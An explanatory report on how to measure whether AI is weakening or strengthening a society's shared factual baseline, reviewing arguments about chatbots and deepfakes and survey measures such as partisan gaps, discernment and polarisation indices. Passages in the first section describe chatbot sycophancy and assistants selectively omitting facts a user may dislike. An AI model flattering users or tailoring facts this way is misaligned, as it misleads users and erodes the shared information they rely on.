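# Measuring whether a society is losing a shared factual baseline because of AI

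## What a shared factual baseline is and how AI could weaken or strengthen it

A shared factual baseline is the set of checkable facts, and ways of checking them, that most people in a society accept regardless of their politics. Suppose, for example, that the national statistical agency reports an unemployment rate of 4.4 percent. Supporters of the governing party credit a recent tax cut for keeping the rate low, while opposition supporters think it would be even lower without the cut. Both sides still accept the figure and agree that the agency's household survey is the right way to measure it. If one side came to believe that the true rate was 12 percent and that the agency was hiding it, the two sides could hardly debate the tax cut's effect on unemployment.

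Worries about losing this baseline are older than AI. In the United States they grew with cable television, then the internet and social media, which gave people many more versions of the news to choose from. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, reached the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether this use is pushing people's factual beliefs apart or bringing them closer together.

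### Agreement, accuracy, sources and common knowledge

People who write about a "shared reality" often confuse several things, including agreement on facts, which means that people give the same answer to a factual question, and accuracy, which means that the answer is right. People can agree on an answer that is badly wrong. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) credits the American media of the mid-20th century with broad public agreement over basic facts, but adds that the same media helped the government wage a war "in the name of lies".

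People rely on common sources when they get their information from the same places. Matthews's *Pro-social media* cites research by the ratings company Nielsen from the mid-1960s, when 90 percent of the televisions on at dinner time were showing one of three network newscasts. By the mid-1970s the share had fallen to 75 percent. Common sources make agreement more likely, but a viewer can watch a newscast and disbelieve it, and two people who read different newspapers can both know the unemployment rate. Audience figures are therefore evidence about one possible cause of agreement, and a poor substitute for asking people what they believe.

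Common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other accepts the fact, is easier to overlook and can fail even when both sides agree. Brady and Finkel argue in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that social media algorithms over-represent extreme voices, which leads Americans to think their fellow citizens are more hostile than they are. People could misjudge each other's factual beliefs in the same way. Most supporters of both parties might accept the 4.4 percent while each group assumes that the other rejects it, and politicians would then treat the number as contested. To detect this, a survey has to ask people both what they believe and what they think the other side believes.

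### Three ways to lose the baseline

Splitting means that groups come to hold different factual beliefs. Shared error means that groups agree at least as much as before, but on something false. General doubt means that people in all groups stop believing true reports as well as false ones.

Some invented figures show why no single number will capture all of these. Suppose a pollster asks supporters of two parties whether they believe one true statement and one false one. The partisan gap is the difference between the parties in the share who believe the true statement. Discernment is the share who believe the true statement minus the share who believe the false one, averaged here over the two parties.

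| Situation | Believe the true statement (party A / party B, %) | Believe the false statement (A / B, %) | Partisan gap (points) | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 / 76 | 20 / 24 | 4 | 56 |
| Splitting | 90 / 50 | 15 / 45 | 40 | 40 |
| Shared error | 62 / 60 | 60 / 58 | 2 | 2 |
| General doubt | 62 / 58 | 2 / 6 | 4 | 56 |

A pollster who tracked only the partisan gap would catch the splitting but would record the shared error as a slight improvement. Discernment collapses under shared error. General doubt leaves both numbers unchanged, because people's belief in true and false statements has fallen by the same amount. The only sign is that average belief in the true statement has dropped from 78 percent to 60. Real cases will be messier, but each problem still needs a different measure. Detecting splitting requires comparing groups, while detecting shared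 error requires comparing people's beliefs with an independently established answer. Detecting general doubt requires tracking how far people believe true reports at all, and how much they trust verification institutions, which are the statistical agencies, courts, news organisations, scientific bodies and fact-checkers whose work is to establish or check facts.

### The case that AI fragments belief

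Making a convincing fake used to take skilled labour. In *The Verification Crisis*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) describe a shift from "disinformation as a craft" to "disinformation as an industry", in which the cost of producing one more good fake approaches zero. Between July and December 2025 they surveyed 21 experts, including AI researchers, company executives, journalists and a member of the European Commission, and asked them to rate the threat from each kind of AI-made material on a scale from 1 to 7. Deepfake video, which shows people doing or saying things they never did, averaged 6.4. Text averaged 6.1, cloned voices 5.9 and still images 5.8. Nineteen of the 21 put election interference by deepfake video among their three most urgent risks.

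Some respondents worried more about text than about video. Journalists can debunk a single fake video, but thousands of machine-written comments and posts create a false impression of what the public thinks, which Loth and colleagues call "synthetic consensus". This is an attack on common knowledge, as described above, and it could do harm even if nobody changed their mind about any fact.

Loth and colleagues call the overall danger "epistemic fragmentation", a term that covers two failures. Their definition, the erosion of society's shared factual basis, suggests people splitting into groups that believe different facts, but a policy adviser among their respondents fears general doubt, in which people "stop believing in the possibility of truth altogether". The ratings are limited evidence because they record the fears of people who already worked on disinformation, AI or digital policy,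 two-thirds of them in Europe, and not what the public believes. The fear about elections has since had one rough test. Campaigns spent at least $137 million on AI-generated ads in the American midterms of November 2026, yet a field report from Harvard's Ash Center, which Kotran quotes, found no standout case by late October of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular group of voters. This counts against the more dramatic predictions, but it is weak evidence against small effects spread over many people, which would not show up as a standout case.

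Tailored answers can divide people without anyone fabricating anything. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, describes how a personal assistant that draws on a user's history might leave out whatever it predicts the user will find irrelevant, distressing or too complex. Two people who ask the same question would then get different selections of the facts, and neither would know what was missing. Chatbots also tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

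Brady and Finkel predict, based on companies' incentives, that advertising will make chatbots more sycophantic. Facebook replaced its chronological feed in 2009 with one that ranked posts by popularity, and they see divisive content as a by-product of its advertising business model. OpenAI had put ads into ChatGPT by February 2026, and within six weeks they were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year. The company says that ads do not influence the answers. Brady and Finkel worry instead that ads will slowly push a company to design for time spent, since users stay longer with a product that flatters them than with one that corrects them. They accept that chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories in experiments, but point out that researchers had set those chatbots up to challenge users with evidence.

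AI can also discredit real evidence. Once everyone knows that software can fake a video, a politician caught on camera taking a bribe can say that the footage is fake. Commentators often call this the liar's dividend, and it works even if no one makes a fake. The result is splitting if each party's supporters reject only the footage that hurts their own side, and general doubt if everybody rejects all footage. Loth and colleagues cite experimental evidence that political deepfakes mainly leave viewers uncertain, and that this uncertainty lowers their trust in news. That points towards doubt more than towards false belief.

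Elizabeth Seger, who works on digital policy at the British think tank Demos, asks what happens when a public in this state faces an emergency. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) defines epistemic security as "a society's collective ability to yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". In September 2025 Demos and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute brought together 30 experts, who invented four crises and mapped how each would unfold. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes one in which hostile states spread exaggerated stories about British banks over time. Small but real thefts from accounts then come to light and look like proof of a cover-up. Deepfakes of trusted financial figures circulate, customers rush to move their money, and the banking apps buckle. When one bank asks the Treasury for emergency support,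 people take it as confirmation that the system is collapsing.

Seger gives real precedents for the steps in the scenarios. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp prompted customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent. After the 2024 Southport attack, official information came slowly, and fabricated stories about the attacker's identity spread before riots broke out. By Seger's account, neither episode needed AI, so the scenarios are best read as an argument about what easily made fakes could add to an existing weakness. Such a panic can be over in days, so an annual survey would miss it.

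In an earlier paper, *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Seger (2023) argued that the level of epistemic security a society needs to cope with the crises it faces is rising. Her case did not depend on the present situation being especially dire. On this view, a shared factual baseline that held steady for a decade could still end up too weak.

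### The case that chatbots draw people together

In January 2026 an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her SUV in Minneapolis, and users of the social network X argued over whether a video showed her trying to run him over. Some asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the site. Grok answered that she had not tried to, and that the agent was not justified in using lethal force, which displeased many conservatives in the thread. The journalist Matthews opens his essay with this exchange because the other leading chatbots, built by rival companies, gave much the same answers.

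He distinguishes diverging media, which give a population more accounts of the world and more varied ones, from converging media, which give it fewer. The printing press was diverging because it let readers compare texts that no medieval monk could have compared, and notice the contradictions. Network television was converging, and he thinks chatbots are too. Their developers train them on very similar text, and they behave in basically the same way for everyone until a user supplies some context. A social media feed, by contrast, makes a separate selection for each person.

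Matthews accepts that convergence is not always good. Television converged on what he calls "an inherently limited and slanted consensus", and in 1961 the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, civil rights activists who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. His main reservation about his theory is AI sycophancy. He suspects that it affects only a minority of users, after very long conversations, but admits that he does not know.

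The philosopher Dan Williams made a fuller argument in March 2026 in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, which Roper (2026) quotes at length in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* Williams argues that social media was a democratising technology that moved influence from experts and editors to ordinary people. He calls large language models, the systems behind chatbots, a "technocratising force" that moves influence back towards expert opinion. He thinks the reason is mostly commercial. AI companies hope to grow rich by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, and partisan or false answers would make the product worse and expose the seller to lawsuits and scandal. Williams also expects chatbots to succeed where human experts have failed, because experts are often partisan or annoying and people feel talked down to. A chatbot can take someone who suspects that vaccines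 cause autism through the evidence, answer that person's particular doubts, and never get tired or rude.

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* used tens of thousands of survey answers about policy and society to test how the most widely used chatbots would steer conversations on the same questions. The answers came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Grok nudged people on average towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. All of these chatbots moved hardliners on both left and right away from the extremes, and this held after he allowed for partisan differences in who uses which chatbot and for sycophancy. Conspiracy beliefs, such as claims of rigged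 elections, were over-represented among people who post on social media, and the chatbots almost never agreed with those beliefs.

UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" because of its method. Even taken at face value, the numbers describe what chatbots do in a conversation, not whether a human hardliner leaves it with a different view and still holds that view a month later. Much of the result also concerns policy positions, and people can become more moderate about immigration policy without agreeing any better on how many immigrants there are. The conspiracy items therefore bear most directly on the baseline. Some evidence about people comes from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which found that voters who looked up political issues with chatbots learned about as much as those who used search engines.

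If AI is making people's beliefs converge, the remaining risk is that they converge on errors. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* argues that AI is a centralising technology but concedes that a shared reality need not be a true one. A handful of companies build the leading models, using overlapping data and staff who move between them, and when the models are wrong they tend to err towards mainstream opinion. That is much better than erring towards a conspiracy forum, but it means that a mainstream mistake would reach nearly everybody at once, leaving few people to notice it. Roper adds that whoever owns the models becomes the new gatekeeper, and notes that Google has been testing its own rewritten headlines on publishers' stories.

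*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI is more likely to reinforce existing habits than to change them, because most people will keep consuming little political news and lasting changes in opinion are hard to produce at scale.

### What a measurement would have to do

Marchal and colleagues write that "quantifying collective epistemic health is an open problem". Any loss of reasoning skill among people who rely on AI may take years to appear, and the technology changes so quickly that a long study may describe products nobody uses any more. They suggest simulating social networks of AI agents before a system is released, following users over time, and tracking changes in stores of knowledge after a new system is released.

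To decide between the two cases, a measurement has to be able to show a weakening baseline, a strengthening one, or no change. It has to put factual questions with known answers to supporters of both parties, and record the partisan gap, accuracy and belief in true reports separately. Chatbots could be narrowing the gap while cheaply made fakes spread general doubt, and an index that combined these measures might show no change. The measurement also has to distinguish people who ask chatbots questions from people who mostly see AI-made material in their feeds, because the arguments that AI strengthens or weakens the baseline are largely about different products.

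Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that researchers must compare chatbot use with whatever it replaces. Using a chatbot may affect a person's grasp of shared facts in opposite ways depending on whether it replaces an hour of social media or a newspaper.

These arguments lead to different predictions. If Matthews and Williams are right, the partisan gap on factual questions should narrow among people who take up chatbots, compared with similar people who keep scrolling social media. If Brady and Finkel are right, the gap should widen as chatbots come to depend on advertising. If the policy adviser in the survey by Loth and colleagues is right, the gap may barely change while belief in true reports falls on both sides.

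## Turning agreement on facts into numbers

The usual measures of factual agreement all start from a table of the share of each group that answers "true" to each statement on a pollster's list, which mixes true and false statements. In an invented example, statements 1 and 2 are true and statements 3 and 4 are false. In group A, 90, 70, 30 and 20 percent answer "true" to statements 1 to 4, respectively. In group B, 85, 45, 55 and 25 percent do. The groups nearly agree about statements 1 and 4. They disagree about statement 2, which is true but makes B's party look bad, and about statement 3, which is false but makes it look good.

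### The mean gap and the correlation

The mean partisan gap is the average distance between the two groups' shares, whichever group is higher. If aⱼ is the share of A who call statement j true, bⱼ is the share of B who do, and n is the number of statements, then

G = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) ÷ n

In the example the distances are 5, 25, 25 and 5, so the mean gap is 15 points. The mean gap is easy to explain to a newspaper reader, but it doesn't depend on which statements are true. If the pollster had mixed up the answer key and statements 3 and 4 were the true ones, the gap would still be 15. It also doesn't show which statements the groups disagree on most, since a 15-point gap on every statement would give the same result. Because a distance is never negative, sampling error pushes the mean gap above zero even when two groups believe the same things.

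The cross-party correlation measures whether the statements that A finds more believable are also the ones that B finds more believable:

r = Σ(aⱼ − ā)(bⱼ − b̄) ÷ √(Σ(aⱼ − ā)² × Σ(bⱼ − b̄)²)

Here ā and b̄ are each group's average share across all the statements, and Σ is the sum over the statements. The result ranges from −1, when one group's shares rise exactly as the other's fall, to 1, when they rise and fall exactly together. In the example it is 0.78.

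*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) used this measure on people who rated items from 1 to 7. For each item, the researchers averaged the ratings of eighteen liberals and, separately, those of the conservatives, then correlated the two sets of means. The correlation was 0.82 when raters did no research, 0.88 when they researched individually and 0.90 in a collective research condition. To check that the rise did not depend on a few items, the researchers redrew the list at random 500 times and recalculated the correlations. In every redraw, the correlation was higher with collective research than with no research. On a second collection of items, the three correlations were 0.83, 0.83 and 0.85, so research made hardly any difference.

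The result depends heavily on which statements the pollster chooses. Suppose the pollster adds two statements, one that 98 percent of both groups call true and one that 2 percent of both groups call true. The correlation rises from 0.78 to 0.91 and the mean gap falls from 15 points to 10, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparisons over time or between countries are fair only if the statements in each poll are equally hard and equally contentious.

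Correlation also ignores any constant distance between the groups. If B's shares were 20 points below A's on all four statements (70, 50, 10 and 0), the correlation would be 1 even though the mean gap was 20. This can be useful if B's supporters become more suspicious of everything. If each of their original shares drops by 20 points, the gap widens from 15 to 22.5, but the correlation stays at 0.78 because the drop doesn't change how they rate the statements relative to one another.

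### Discernment and the average level of belief

To bring in the truth, the pollster has to average the true and false statements separately. Call the average share of a group who believe the true statements T, and the average share who believe the false ones F. Then

discernment D = T − F

average level of belief M = (T + F) ÷ 2

For group A, T is 80 percent and F is 25 percent, so discernment is 55 points. For group B, T is 65 percent and F is 40 percent, so discernment is 25 points. Average belief is 52.5 percent in both groups.

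Discernment does not show whether a group errs by believing too much or too little. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) measured this as "skepticism bias", the error people make on true news minus the error they make on false news. If T and F are the average ratings of true and false news on a percentage scale, and M is the average of the two, the bias is (100 − T) − F, or 100 − 2M, so it carries the same information as the average level of belief. The paper pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, but they were also somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, by 0.32 standard deviations. Fact-checkers had already identified the false items in these studies, so the result may not apply to subtler errors.

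The average level of belief is just as easy to misread on its own, because it falls both when people stop believing true reports and when they learn to reject false ones. In the example, it would drop from 52.5 to 37.5 if both groups kept their belief in the true statements and only 2.5 percent of people still believed the false ones, which would be a great improvement. It would also drop to 37.5 if every share fell by 15 points.

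### Three changes to the example

The table below shows how splitting, shared error and general doubt would each change belief in the same four statements. Under splitting, group A moves towards the truth on statements 2 and 3, and group B moves away from it. Under shared error, belief in both false statements rises by 20 points in both groups. Under general doubt, all eight shares fall by 15 points.

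| | Start | Splitting | Shared error | General doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, statements 1–4 (%) | 90, 70, 30, 20 | 90, 80, 20, 20 | 90, 70, 50, 40 | 75, 55, 15, 5 |
| Group B, statements 1–4 (%) | 85, 45, 55, 25 | 85, 35, 65, 25 | 85, 45, 75, 45 | 70, 30, 40, 10 |
| Mean gap (points) | 15 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Correlation | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Discernment, A / B (points) | 55 / 25 | 65 / 15 | 35 / 5 | 55 / 25 |
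| Average level of belief (%) | 52.5 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

Splitting shows up in the gap and the correlation but not in any figure for the whole population, because A's gain in discernment cancels B's loss and the average of the two stays at 40 points. Pollsters therefore have to publish discernment separately for each group. General doubt doesn't show up in the gap, discernment or the correlation, only in the average level of belief.

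In the shared-error column, the correlation falls from 0.78 to 0.53 even though the two groups are no further apart on any statement. This happens because a correlation depends on how large the groups' disagreement is relative to the differences between statements that both groups agree on. At the start, both groups believed the true statements much more than the false ones, and this common pattern made up most of the variation in their answers. When belief in the false statements rises, the shares believing true and false statements move closer together, so the common pattern shrinks while the disagreement stays the same size.

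The numerator of the correlation formula equals the variation in the two groups' average share (the sum, over the statements, of its squared distance from the overall mean) minus a quarter of the variation in the gap between the groups. At the start this is 2,250 − 325 = 1,925. Shared error reduces the first term, giving 1,050 − 325 = 725. Splitting increases the second term, giving 2,250 − 1,025 = 1,225. A falling correlation can therefore mean either that the parties have moved apart or that both have become worse at telling true from false, and the mean gap is needed to tell which.

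### When doubt looks like a loss of discernment

The general doubt in the table is unrealistically tidy, because it takes the same 15 points off every share. Real doubt would more likely work through the standard of evidence that people demand before they call something true. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates that standard from people's ability to tell true from false. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, used it to calculate two scores for each person:

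truth sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

acceptance threshold c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

H is the share of true headlines the person judges true, and FA (for "false alarms") is the share of false headlines the person judges true. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A person with a higher threshold rejects more headlines, both true and false.

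If we treat group A's averages as one person's scores, with H at 0.80 and FA at 0.25, truth sensitivity is 1.52. Now suppose A's members raise their threshold by one unit but remain equally good at telling true from false. Belief in the true statements falls from 80 to 44 percent, belief in the false ones from 25 to 5 percent, and discernment from 55 points to 39. A pollster tracking only T − F would report that people had become worse at spotting falsehoods, when they had only become more suspicious. A pollster who tracked T and F separately would also see the sharp fall in belief in true statements, which reveals the added suspicion.

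Rating scales make the problem worse. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) works through a case in which people rate news from 1 to 7 and their ability to tell true from false stays the same. When they spread their answers over the whole scale, the mean rating for true news exceeds the mean for false news by 1.00. When they answer mostly with 1s and 7s, the difference is 2.18. If supporters of one party simply prefer emphatic answers, they will look twice as discerning as equally able people who use the whole scale.

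Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve instead. For each point on the scale, the curve plots the share of true items rated at or above that point against the share of false items rated at or above it. The area beneath the curve is 0.5 for people who are guessing and 1 for people who rate every true item above every false one. Across the three patterns of scale use that Higham and colleagues tried, the difference in means varied by 1.18 and the area by only 0.02. The area requires graded answers. If a survey only asks "true or false?", researchers can report d′, which assumes that people's impressions of true and false items follow bell curves of equal width.

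People also set different thresholds for headlines that suit their side and headlines that do not, a difference Hubeny and colleagues call "myside bias". Pfänder and Altay found the same pattern across 31 samples. Whether a headline suited the reader's politics had no detectable effect on discernment, but people were much more sceptical of headlines that did not (by 0.78 standard deviations). So a partisan gap can appear even when both parties are equally good at telling true from false, because each doubts the other side's news, including the true news. If the list of statements is long enough, it is worth splitting T and F by which party each statement favours.

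Changes in the average level of belief are more informative than the level itself. In the political study by Hubeny and colleagues, 274 Americans judged 46 percent of true headlines and 28 percent of false ones to be true. In their study of statements about COVID-19 vaccines, the figures were 66 and 24 percent. The two studies used different people and different statements, so we can't conclude that the public trusts vaccine news more than political news. A pollster needs repeated surveys with comparable statements to interpret the average level.

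Some survey designs cannot measure doubt. Barack Obama complained in 2018 that Americans "don't share a common baseline of facts", and Angelucci and Prat (2024), in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, set out to test the idea with 11 surveys of about 15,000 people in all. Each quiz had three true and three false political news stories, and respondents earned a dollar for picking the three true ones. In the main sample, people selected each true story 75 percent of the time on average and each false one 25 percent of the time. Everyone in the main analysis picked exactly three of the six stories, so those two figures must add up to 100, and the average level of belief is always 50 percent, whatever happens to public trust.

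In the model that Angelucci and Prat fitted to the quiz answers, a person's belief in a story depends on their discernment, how easy the story is to judge, whether it suits their party, and how sceptical or credulous they are towards news in general. That last term shifts belief in all six stories by the same amount, so it has no effect on which three the person picks. These quizzes are a good way to measure discernment, and the money discourages careless answers, but a society could come to doubt news in general without any change in the results.

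### Spread within groups and between them

A 25-point gap sounds large, but it may be small beside the differences among people in the same party. To compare the two, give each person a 1 for answering "true" and a 0 for answering "false". Then add up the squared distances of all the individual answers from the overall average. This total splits exactly into two parts, one from the distance between the groups' averages and one from the spread of individuals around their own group's average. Mehlhaff (2023), in *A Group-Based Approach to Measuring Polarization*, calls the first part's share of the total the cluster-polarization coefficient:

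CPC = spread between groups ÷ total spread

The coefficient is 0 when the groups have the same average and 1 when the groups differ but everyone within each group gives identical answers. On statement 2 in the example, 70 percent of A and 45 percent of B answer "true", which gives a coefficient of 6 percent if the groups are of equal size. Over all four statements it starts at 4.2 percent, rises to 13.3 percent under splitting, and barely changes under shared error (3.9 percent) or general doubt (4.6 percent). These low values mean that two supporters of the same party disagree about these statements nearly as much as two supporters of rival parties do.

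Mehlhaff counted 322 articles on polarisation in eight political science journals since 2000, and 57 percent of them relied on the difference between group averages. To show what this leaves out, he simulated two populations, each with two groups whose averages were about 4 units apart. His polarisation coefficient was 0.50 when opinions within each group were widely scattered and 0.94 when they were tightly bunched. The bunched case is more worrying for a shared baseline, because nobody in one group holds the beliefs of the other.

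Small samples inflate the coefficient because chance alone produces some difference between groups. Mehlhaff gives a correction based on the number of people, variables and groups. In the starting example, the corrected coefficient is 4.0 percent with 1,000 people per group but about zero with 50, so researchers using the smaller survey could not distinguish the example from a society with no partisan difference.

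Age, income and education could divide people's factual beliefs more deeply than politics does, and a survey that only compares parties would miss those divisions. Angelucci and Prat estimate that partisans are about 2 percentage points more likely to pick a true story over a false one if the true story reflects well on their party. They estimate that an older, high-income, college-educated white man is 18 points more likely to pick the true story than someone with the opposite characteristics.

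The coefficient has its own weakness: it treats each statement separately, so it can't show whether the same people believe several falsehoods. In group B, 55 percent believe statement 3 and 25 percent believe statement 4. As much as a quarter of the group could believe both falsehoods, or nobody could, and every number given so far would be the same. Yet a large bloc of people who accept a whole set of false claims is a different problem from scattered mistakes. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of measures based on variance, which can be higher when people's views on different issues are random than when two camps disagree mildly about everything.

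### More than two groups

In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) separate nine meanings of "polarization", any one of which can rise while another stays still or falls. Several describe groups by how far apart their averages are, how much their opinions overlap, how united each group is, and how equal the groups are in size. Most democracies have more than two parties, and many people support none. To measure distance and overlap among several groups, Bramson and colleagues advise comparing every pair and then combining the results, with care if the number of groups changes over time.

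Averaging across groups can hide a gap between two of them. Suppose the pollster adds a group C of non-partisans, of whom 80, 60, 40 and 30 percent call the four statements true. The mean gap is 10 points between A and C, and 10 between B and C. The average over all three pairs is 11.7, which is lower than 15 even though A and B are as far apart as before. It is safer to publish the gap and the correlation for every pair and to highlight the worst.

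The cluster-polarization coefficient extends to any number of groups without this step. Mehlhaff tested it and other measures on the political positions of elites in six Western countries, using experts' placements of the parties as the benchmark. The coefficient ranked Spain highest and Germany and Italy lowest, as the experts did, while the difference in averages ranked the United States as the least polarised of the six. The coefficient can be sensitive to large differences in group size. If B shrank from half the population to 5 percent without changing its beliefs, the coefficient in the starting example would drop from 4.2 percent to 0.9 percent, while the gap would stay at 15. Both numbers are right, but readers need the group sizes to interpret either, because a small group rejecting common facts is not the same as half the country doing so.

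Economists often use an index that the economists Esteban and Ray proposed in 1994. It adds up the antagonism between every pair of people, and antagonism grows with the distance between them and with the size of the group that each belongs to:

P = Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ^(1+α) × πⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here πᵢ is the size of group i, dᵢⱼ is the distance between groups i and j, and α sets how much weight the index gives to belonging to a large group. When α is 0, the index reduces to the Gini index, a measure of inequality. Many applied papers set α to 1.

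Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, found that the index can rank societies in the wrong order. Suppose three equal groups believe on average 0, 1 and 2 of two false stories. Then half the middle group moves to 0.1 and the other half to 1.9. Most people would say that this society has become more divided, but with α at 1 the index falls from 8 to 7.45 (counting each original group as one unit). The formula treats the people at 0 and at 0.1 as separate small groups, which lowers the index by more than the extra distance raises it. If distance is squared instead, the index rises from 12 to 14.2. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol prove that squared distance still satisfies the conditions that Esteban and Ray laid down. Because the choice of distance measure can reverse the result, the index is better as a supplement than as the headline figure for tracking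 a factual baseline.

### Audiences of platforms

The same formulas work if the groups are the audiences of different platforms, or people who ask chatbots about the news and people who do not. But people choose their platforms and can switch between them. Suppose platforms X and Y have 100 users each, and half of each audience believes a false story. Then 20 believers move from X to Y, and 20 non-believers move from Y to X. The gap between the audiences goes from 0 to 40 points without anyone changing their mind, and a careless analyst could mistake this for an effect of the platforms. Young and colleagues call the equivalent problem with parties "sorting". A pollster can guard against it by following the same people over time and keeping each person in the audience they started in.

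Audiences also overlap. Suppose 80 percent of people who use only X believe the story, compared with 60 percent of those who use both X and Y and 40 percent of those who use only Y. If half of each audience uses both, 70 percent of X's full audience and 50 percent of Y's believe the story, so the gap is 20 points instead of 40. Treating "only X", "only Y" and "both" as three separate groups keeps the overlap from shrinking the gap.

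Another approach groups people by their answers. Young and colleagues use an algorithm called k-means to divide people into two clusters, making the people within each cluster as similar as possible. They report the distance between the clusters, the spread within them, and how equal they are in size. They applied this to Americans' positions on policy issues from 1988 to 2024 and found that polarisation had increased, mainly because the clusters moved apart between 2008 and 2020. Since the clusters don't depend on people's stated party, sorting does not affect the result. The method could work on factual questions too, but the algorithm always returns two clusters, even in a population with no real divide. On a factual quiz, the clusters might also separate people who follow the news from those who do not.

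### What to report together

Reporting on two groups takes at least seven numbers, plus the size of each group. Four of them are the shares of each group who believe the true statements and the shares who believe the false ones. Subtracting one share from the other gives a group's discernment, and averaging them gives its average level of belief, but neither result alone is enough to recover the shares. For the same reason, *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, which presents a psychological test of how well people judge news, reports scores for detecting real news, detecting fake news, distrust and naivety alongside the overall score for discernment.

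The fifth number is the mean gap. Without it, disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out. If 90 percent of A and 50 percent of B believe one true statement, and the figures are reversed for another, both groups average 70 percent and appear to agree. The sixth is the correlation, which helps distinguish a party that has become more suspicious of everything from one that has come to believe different things. The seventh is the share of the total spread that lies between the groups, which helps readers judge whether party is an important dividing line. With more than two groups, the gap and the correlation are needed for every pair.

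Readers can calculate all seven from the group sizes and the table of shares for each statement, so the pollster should publish that table in full, with the wording of the statements. The pollster should also publish the anonymised individual answers, because the table does not show whether the people who believe one falsehood also believe the others.

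## Choosing and wording the factual questions

The formulas above all use people's answers to a list of statements, so a pollster can change every result by changing the list or the answer options. The pollster has to decide what counts as a fact, which facts to include, whether to keep the same list from one survey to the next, whether to allow "not sure" as an answer, and whether to record how confident people are. Three American surveys made these choices very differently. Angelucci and Prat ran the news quizzes described earlier. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, publishes the *Reality Gap Index*, which tracks belief in false claims circulating online. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, instead asked people whether the two parties' voters can agree on basic facts, and Shearer (2025), *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot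 agree on basic facts*, reports the latest answers.

| | Angelucci and Prat | NewsGuard | Shearer, for Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick the three true stories out of six | Mark three false claims as true, false or not sure | Say whether the parties' voters can agree on basic facts |
| Who picks the statements | Journalists, and the fact-checking site Snopes | NewsGuard's analysts | Nobody, as there are none |
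| Timing | 11 surveys, June 2019 to March 2022 | Monthly from June 2025, quarterly in 2026 | 2016 and 2025 |
| Sample | About 15,000 in total | 1,000 per survey | 9,482 in 2025 |
| Main result | 47% confidently choose the true story, 3% the fake one | 49% believed at least one claim in June 2025 | 80% said they cannot agree |

### Who decides what counts as a fact

Americans do not agree on who should settle a factual question. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), 60 percent of adults said they were very or extremely likely to accept something as fact if it was based in data, compared with 49 percent if scientists had verified it and 39 percent if an academic institution had. Pollsters cannot leave the decision to respondents either. When KFF (2023), an American health policy organisation, asked people for an example of COVID-19 misinformation they had come across, some cited the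 claim that masks stop the spread and others cited the claim that they do not.

Angelucci and Prat measured belief in "journalistic truth", meaning what mainstream journalists consider both true and important, and did not claim that the selection was objective. In the American Economic Association's *Information inequality* (2024), Angelucci said this at least replaced the researchers' subjectivity with that of "the quote, experts, unquote". Stating whose judgment was used helps readers interpret the results. If Democrats score higher than Republicans, the finding is that Democrats' beliefs are closer to those of mainstream journalists, and a reader who thinks journalists lean left can discount it. If the pollster picks the statements by unstated criteria, the same result is much harder to interpret.

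This problem often undermines arguments about fact-checkers. *Zero Lies! So Far in 2026, PolitiFact Implies the Democrats NEVER Mangle* (2026), from the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, counted ratings of politicians by the fact-checking site PolitiFact in the first quarter of 2026. PolitiFact had rated Republicans "Mostly False" or worse in 22 of 32 checks, and Democrats in none of 11. The count can't show whether PolitiFact was biased or Republican politicians made more false claims, because nobody outside PolitiFact knows which claims its staff considered but chose not to check.

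NewsGuard has faced similar complaints. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* describes an outside check of the company's ratings of news sites. The sites NewsGuard had not covered did not lean systematically towards either side. Right-leaning American sites did get lower scores, which one of the researchers attributed to small partisan sites lacking the editorial practices and transparency that NewsGuard looks for. These findings are reassuring about the ratings, but choosing three false claims from everything that circulates in a month is a separate and more subjective judgement.

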